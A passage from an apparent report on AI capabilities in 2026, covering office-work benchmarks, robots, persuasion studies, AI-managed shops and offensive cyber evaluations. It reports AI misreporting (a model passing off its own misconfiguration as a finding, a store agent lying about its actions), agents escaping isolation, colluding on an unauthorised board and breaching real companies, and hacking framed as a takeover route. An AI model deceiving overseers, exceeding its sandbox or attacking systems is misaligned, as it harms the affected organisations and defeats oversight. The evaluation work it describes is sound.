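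The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

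In one failed task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text each model could produce so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This mistake is worse than an incomplete report because it would mislead a reader who didn't check the settings.

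Fable 5.1 failed a design task more visibly. Despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, it produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. A test like this should lose tasks as they are automated, but its score then leaves out what AI already does well. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six next-generation models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch is one small employer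 whose business is research on AI, so its tasks are probably closer to the models' strengths than most office work is.

### Tests with and without the context supplied

AI does nearly as well as experts on some other tests of office work and scores almost zero on others, mostly because the tests differ in how they supply information and how they grade the work.

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compared the models' work with a person's without knowing which was which. OpenAI sells some of the models it tested, but a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, did best and nearly matched the professionals. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from about 10% to 35% in a year.

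The best RLI agent failed 97.5% of its projects in the same autumn. GDPval's prompts include everything the model needs to know, and the result is typically a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. RLI's freelance projects can require an animation or a 3D model. The human experts who graded GDPval also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which relays a criticism by the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

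AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, simulates office projects that last several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 scored highest but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, and a busy manager would probably miss those details too.

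The RLI accepts work that is as good as a professional's, even if the professional's work has flaws, while AA-Briefcase counts only work that meets every requirement on its list. The same model therefore scored 15.8% on the RLI and 3% on AA-Briefcase.

SemiAnalysis published its own test, GDPx, in November 2026. Fourteen companies that specialise in making such tests contributed 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose fields where they expect frontier models to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The score is the average chance of passing a task in one attempt, with every field weighted equally. Finance and law tasks are graded pass or fail. In one finance task, an agent must search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company.

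When GDPx launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. By 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Both models' safety filters block some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), which lowers their scores. Scores are also low partly because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks hard enough to separate future models. GDPx can show which model is better, but its scores aren't an estimate of how much legal or financial work AI can do.

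Individual demonstrations can look much more impressive than any of these scores. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, set prices, and wrote a marketing plan. However, only paying customers could show whether the business would earn what Mollick asked for.

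### Using a computer

Much of this work depends on operating software with a screen, mouse and keyboard. METR estimated in 2025 that AI's ability to do this lagged its coding ability by about two years, but it has improved quickly. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark that METR used, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a score of 72.9% for Fable 5.1.

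These scores suggest that the lag behind coding may have shrunk, but nobody can convert them into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people. Although the scores seem to conflict with the center's view that agents are worst at operating professional software, both can be right. An agent that completes seven out of ten desktop tasks will often make at least one serious mistake in a project with dozens of such steps, and an RLI project also has to look good to a client.

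### Slow progress, or fast progress from a low start?

Simple arithmetic shows why success at whole jobs can stay low while the parts improve. Suppose that a job has n requirements, that the agent meets each one with probability q, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of meeting all of them is then:

p = qⁿ

If every job has 20 requirements, an agent that meets each requirement 90% of the time completes 12% of jobs. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Real mistakes are not independent, and some requirements are much harder than others, but the pattern fits Epoch's finding that models could meet 65% of the requirements without finishing a single task acceptably. The share of acceptable jobs can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even if the underlying skills improve steadily.

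Odds of success, used in the last section, allow a rough comparison with coding. The table adds results for two successive Anthropic models on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and FrontierSWE v2, a coding test. The newer model's scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Test | Rise in success rate | Growth in the odds |
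|---|---|---|
| RLI, best agent | 2.5% to 15.8% | 7.3 times in about eight months |
| GDPval, OpenAI's models | about 10% to 35% | about 5 times in a year |
| AutomationBench, Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 31.4% to 51.4% | 2.3 times in about two months |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding), Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 56.3% to 69.9% | 1.8 times in about two months |

METR's data implied that the odds of success on software tasks grow about sixfold a year, or 2.7-fold with the flatter slope that the MIT team fitted. The RLI figure is higher than both. Allowing only for chance, the true growth over the eight months could be anywhere from 3-fold to 18-fold, but even 3-fold is about fivefold a year. An unknown part of that growth came from the bigger budgets and the critic agent. The comparison between the Fable models is less affected by this problem because both tests cover the same two models. It also shows a larger gain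 in office work than in coding, but it covers only one pair of models from one company. The AutomationBench scores come from two different articles, though both report 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that they used the same version of the test.

These tests show office and creative work starting much lower than coding, but they don't show it improving more slowly. If the odds of passing an RLI project kept growing as they did up to July 2026, the best agent would pass half of the projects by about early 2027. If half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from the better set-up, and the set-up stopped improving, it would reach half in about September 2027. Both dates extrapolate from two points, and Fable 5's July score is too old to show whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 fits the trend.

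Growth could also slow well before then. The early successes were in a few kinds of work, such as audio and image generation, where AI tools already did most of the job. If many of Fable 5's 38 successes are of the same sort, agents will run out of easy projects, and the remaining ones may depend on skills that have improved less. Newer models also don't always do better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 1.25% of the projects, half the rate of the older Manus agent that led the field at launch.

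## Does AI lag at physical and social work?

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to the client, yet many jobs consist mostly of one or the other. Apart from driving, robots remain far behind people at physical work in places not set up for them. The evidence on social tasks is more mixed. AI has beaten champion debaters at changing strangers' minds in a short text chat, but AI agents that managed a shop and a café for months lost money and relied on their staff to catch mistakes.

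### Robots in homes, warehouses and factories

In simulated homes, robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, presents this as the success rate on real household tasks. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator whose designers asked people which chores they wanted a robot to do and built 1,000 of them into virtual homes. Each chore requires the robot to move around the home and handle a series of objects. In a 2025 competition, the winning system completed 12.4% of the test chores and met about a quarter of the individual goals.

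Stanford HAI contrasts this with RLBench, on which the best system succeeds 89.4% of the time, up from about 48% in 2022, and concludes that robots cope with predictable laboratories but not with unpredictable homes. But RLBench is also a simulation. Its 18 tasks are short, such as picking up or stacking objects, and the system gets 100 demonstrations of each. The household chores are long, so mistakes compound as they do over an office project. A robot that got each step right 89.4% of the time, with independent mistakes, would finish a 19-step chore about 12% of the time. Length could therefore explain much of the gap between the two scores, though the tests also differ in other ways. A real kitchen is probably harder than either simulation.

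Companies mostly publish how much work their robots have done in real workplaces, not how often the robots succeed. A humanoid robot from Figure AI spent 11 months on the line at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is one part every 50 seconds for about 26 hours a week. The figures don't include how often the robot dropped a part or a person had to step in. The task was also repetitive, since an assembly line presents the same parts in the same place each time.

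There is even less evidence from shops and warehouses. Several of the robots that companies offer for retail and logistics are steered remotely by a person, so they show that the hardware can do the work but not that AI can. Stanford HAI complains that robot makers tend to give intended uses and future delivery dates instead of verified operational data. The lag in ordinary buildings is probably large, but there is no good success rate to measure it with.

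### Driving is the exception

By late 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo ran about 2,500 driverless cars in five US cities and provided around 450,000 trips a week, or roughly 26 per car per day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up from 4 million the year before. Both companies operate mainly where the weather is good, and remote staff can take over when necessary. Ride counts measure how far a company has expanded its service, so their growth can't be compared directly with METR's finding that Tesla's driving improved slowly.

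Driving probably came first because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to grip, lift and pour. Lane markings and traffic laws also make streets similar to one another. Cars fitted with cameras record people driving, and nobody records laundry on that scale.

### Why robots lag

Stanford HAI considers data the biggest constraint. Many robotics researchers now train vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. One such model, from the company Physical Intelligence, can make different types of robot fold laundry without separate training for each. But every example such a model learns from requires either a physical robot doing the task or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive.

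The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has people steer about 100 humanoid robots for up to 17 hours a day to collect training data, which would yield at most about 620,000 hours a year. Language models train on billions of pages, and reading one billion pages at two minutes each would take about 33 million hours. The comparison is crude, because an hour of robot video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but it gives a sense of the shortage of robot data. Developers are trying to fill the gap with AI models that generate artificial physics data, such as Nvidia's Cosmos.

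Trial and error is also slow for robots. A coding model can try thousands of solutions at once and test each one, while a robot has to attempt the task in real time, and then someone has to put the objects back.

Even an AI controller as good as a human worker would take years to replace most physical labour, because factories have to build each robot. A company can give a better language model to all of its customers in a day. Robot prices have fallen, and one small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree starts at $4,900, while the Norwegian company 1X is asking about $20,000 for its household robot. But AgiBot has made only about 10,000 robots.

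AI's strength in coding does help people who work with robots. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a robot dog to perform tasks. The team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than the team with only the internet. The experiment compared just two teams and was run by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

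### Can a model's advice replace skilled hands?

If a model can talk an untrained person through skilled manual work, the shortage of capable robots matters less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The tasks modelled viral reverse genetics (making a virus from its known genetic sequence). This is useful in research but could also help someone make a biological weapon.

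Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62).

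The intermediate results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Some of the difficulties came from the models' advice rather than from manual work. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could avoid these errors even if users' manual skills didn't improve. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that written advice doesn't easily replace seeing a technique. People in the AI group also became less convinced over the weeks that the models were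 helping them.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with late-2026 models. It does show that high scores on biology tests didn't lead to comparable success in the laboratory.

### Short persuasion

A language model has none of these problems in text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

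The table shows how many points more than the control group each group of human persuaders moved opinion, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. Afterwards, 43 of them practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, although the debaters' improvement was not statistically significant.

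The AI won by writing more, and faster. Its replies came almost instantly and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

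This suggests that AI's advantage comes more from speed than from better rhetoric, so it may not carry over to other settings. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. A phone call would remove much of that handicap, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test spoken or face-to-face conversation. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and an AI may not be more persuasive than a doctor or friend the listener already trusts.

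The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence. A pound is a small stake, so this is limited evidence about large donations or votes.

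Most of the AI's effect on opinion wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations with the same AI would add up, which matters more than the effect of one chat for accounts of takeover that rely on persuasion.

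### Selling to people who push back

AI is worse at resisting pressure. On τ-bench, where a model must help simulated shop and airline customers while following company rules, the best models succeeded on 63% to 70% of tasks in early 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

Real customers are harder for AI to handle. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

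In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent newer models and customer-record software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Customers could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

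Unlike an office shop, which has friendly customers and pays no rent, Andon Market in San Francisco is a real store. Andon Labs opened it on 1 April 2026 and gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna chose the merchandise, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff.

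After about five months, just over $60,000 remained. The shop had taken in around $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gives the balance as $61,200. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was "down $62,000", but that figure is probably the balance misread as a loss.

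The full loss is probably greater than the $40,000 missing from the account. If all the revenue went into the account, about $60,000 was spent from it. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and the AI bill total $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for stock and three employees' wages. Andon Labs must therefore be paying some costs separately.

Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.4% on the business school cases described earlier. An agent can evidently know what a manager should do and still not do it consistently for five months. Luna charged $48, for example, for a book that normally sells for $25.

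A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April did worse. Its AI manager, Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, obtained an outdoor seating permit and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and repeatedly missed the deadline for ordering bread. In its first months the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to Ynet's Hebrew report *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Mona cut its orders after Andon Labs switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

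These trials can't show that AI runs shops worse than people do. New shops often lose money in their first months, no human manager ran a matching shop for comparison, and neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the best models of late 2026. The individual mistakes the AI managers made are more informative than the shops' losses.

### Managing staff and keeping their trust

Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. It also posted an employee's salary in a public channel and messaged staff late at night. One employee, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

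The AI store manager Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Entrepreneur describes Luna responding only with cheerful reassurance, but The Free Press Journal, citing logs that Andon Labs published, describes repeated warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after that request, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

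Some of the leniency may come from how developers train models to behave rather than from limits on what the models can do. Petersson told reporters that in other tests more ruthless models made more money. A developer could probably make Luna stricter without making it more capable, though its staff might like it less.

Trust is harder to restore. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an OECD entry summarizing NBC News reporting, records that Luna made false statements about its own actions and monitored workers. In Stockholm, a barista said that every delivery worried him because he never knew what Mona had ordered. These are anecdotes from two small workplaces in their first months with an AI manager. In the donation experiment, by contrast, people who chatted with an AI once, typically for ten minutes, rated it as more empathetic than others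 rated the professional canvassers.

### Memory, context and accountability

Many of the agents' mistakes were memory failures. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and older text is lost unless the system stores it elsewhere and looks it up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says Mona repeated orders because its earlier purchases had dropped out of its context window. Luna's lost attendance policy seems to have the same cause, along with agents' tendency not to act until someone prompts them. Project Vend's second phase suggests that better record-keeping can help, so this part of the lag may shrink fairly quickly.

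Mona made other mistakes because it didn't know the café. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes the story from Andon Labs. The agent knew the café mostly through messages and documents, while anyone standing in the kitchen could see that there was no stove. Cameras and longer experience might give it some of this knowledge, but so far staff have provided it.

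Even a more capable AI agent would need a person or company to sign its contracts and answer for its decisions. Luna can advertise a job, interview applicants by phone and extend an offer (Fortune, 2026), but Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. The lab has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law, though a more capable agent would need fewer corrections. In Sweden, most official business requires BankID, an electronic identity tied to a person's national number, which Mona could not get.

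## How strong is AI at finding and exploiting security flaws?

An attacker can break into a computer network using only text and code, so hacking avoids most of the obstacles that held AI back in shops and kitchens. The attacker has to find a vulnerability (a weakness in software or its setup), build an exploit that takes advantage of it, and then move through the network towards a goal, usually without alerting its defenders. In accounts of takeover, hacking is how an AI system gets money, computers or copies of itself that its developer doesn't control. In spring 2024, the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking exercises. By December 2026, two models had taken control of a simulated company network, which security experts had helped to harden, in every run they finished.

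### From beginners' exercises to day-long tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

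AISI also calculates a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines the horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For just over a third of the tasks, the length is based on how long experts took to complete them, and experts estimated the rest. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, to keep results comparable over the years.

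In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

It is hard to tell how far above, because the suite has too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before Mythos Preview, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is about five doublings, which would take nearly two years at the February rate. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model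 at hacking when it was released, so the true jump was probably smaller than this suggests.

Until early 2026, AI's hacking ability improved about as fast as its other software skills. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. For hacking, the doubling time is between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out of the data. Including Mythos Preview shortens the software doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, but the model rose above the hacking trend. It may therefore have improved hacking more than software skills in general, though both sets of tasks were by then close to the limit of what they could measure.

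*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a similar jump with different data. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, as Epoch AI does for the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal. Epoch AI thinks many of them were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or at benchmarks that both models had nearly maxed out.

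### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, which single exercises don't test. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent gets a goal and has to find the whole path to it. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

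In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had finished.

As with office projects, a small gain in reliability at each step can double an agent's success rate on a long attack. If the steps are equally hard and mistakes are independent, an agent that finishes all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts gets each step right about 96% of the time, while one that finishes in 6 of 10 gets each right about 98% of the time. This helps explain how a new version of the same model did so much better.

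AI agents also get further through cyberattacks when they can use more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 with different amounts of it. Each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per run and expects it would have got further with more.

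But The Last Ones is an easy target. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. To create a harder test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its security. Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack route that nobody planted, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

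The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems apart. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they got no guidance on how to do it. AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both models had succeeded.

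| Simulated network | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
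| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation for these results. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test's designers know the field well, but they underestimated how quickly it would advance.

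GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts on networks of this kind. AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

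### How much Zero Energy leaves out

A mistake in the test's set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise". The results are therefore much better evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network than of how they would get in. AISI plans to include both starting positions in the next version of the test.

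Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security staff and no other AI watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that builds up in a real company. Some of these differences make the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of old equipment and careless users would usually make it harder.

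Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be better protected than many real company networks. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

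AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure skill, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. But an ordinary customer couldn't get the same results from the public version without first defeating the safeguards.

### Flaws in real software

Simulations can't show whether models find flaws that people have missed in software that millions use, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers some evidence. When the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws in important software.

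Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. In an early update, Anthropic reported 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities and 62.4% were high or critical in severity. If the rest were similar, the total would be about 3,900 high or critical flaws.

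Most of the model's findings were therefore real, but it exaggerated the severity of more than a quarter of them. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found the same tendency when it compared Claude's ratings with the software maintainers' ratings.

Finding flaws has moved much faster than fixing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 9 November, Anthropic had logged 37,966 findings and made 7,349 of them public, but had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck could attribute 442 official vulnerability records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published that year, and knew of only two that attackers had used.

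On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, 629 of them patched. This count has more fixes but fewer flaws than the earlier one. The two probably cover different stages of the process as well as different dates, so they can't be compared directly. In both, most of the flaws were still unpatched.

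A low number of fixes doesn't by itself show that the flaws are unimportant. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a human bottleneck, because maintainers have to confirm each report before they can repair anything. But some reports waste the maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends out findings without human review.

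The curl project's results are also the best reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch AI points out that spending on the search for flaws also rose sharply, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If the models were shown the relevant code, AISLE's test was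 easier than a real search, because most of the difficulty is in knowing where to look.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview improved much more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Being able to build working exploits also makes it better at finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Reviewers then have fewer false alarms to check.

By October, exploitation had advanced further. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that an unreleased Claude model combined several flaws into working attacks on Google Chrome, Apple's Safari and Android. Attackers usually need several flaws that work together because modern software has layers of protection. These claims come from Anthropic, but outsiders can check some of them. Google assigned 62 public identifiers to the Chrome flaws and has patched them, and Apple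 has fixed the Safari flaw.

### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

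Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a harmful software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 computers. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

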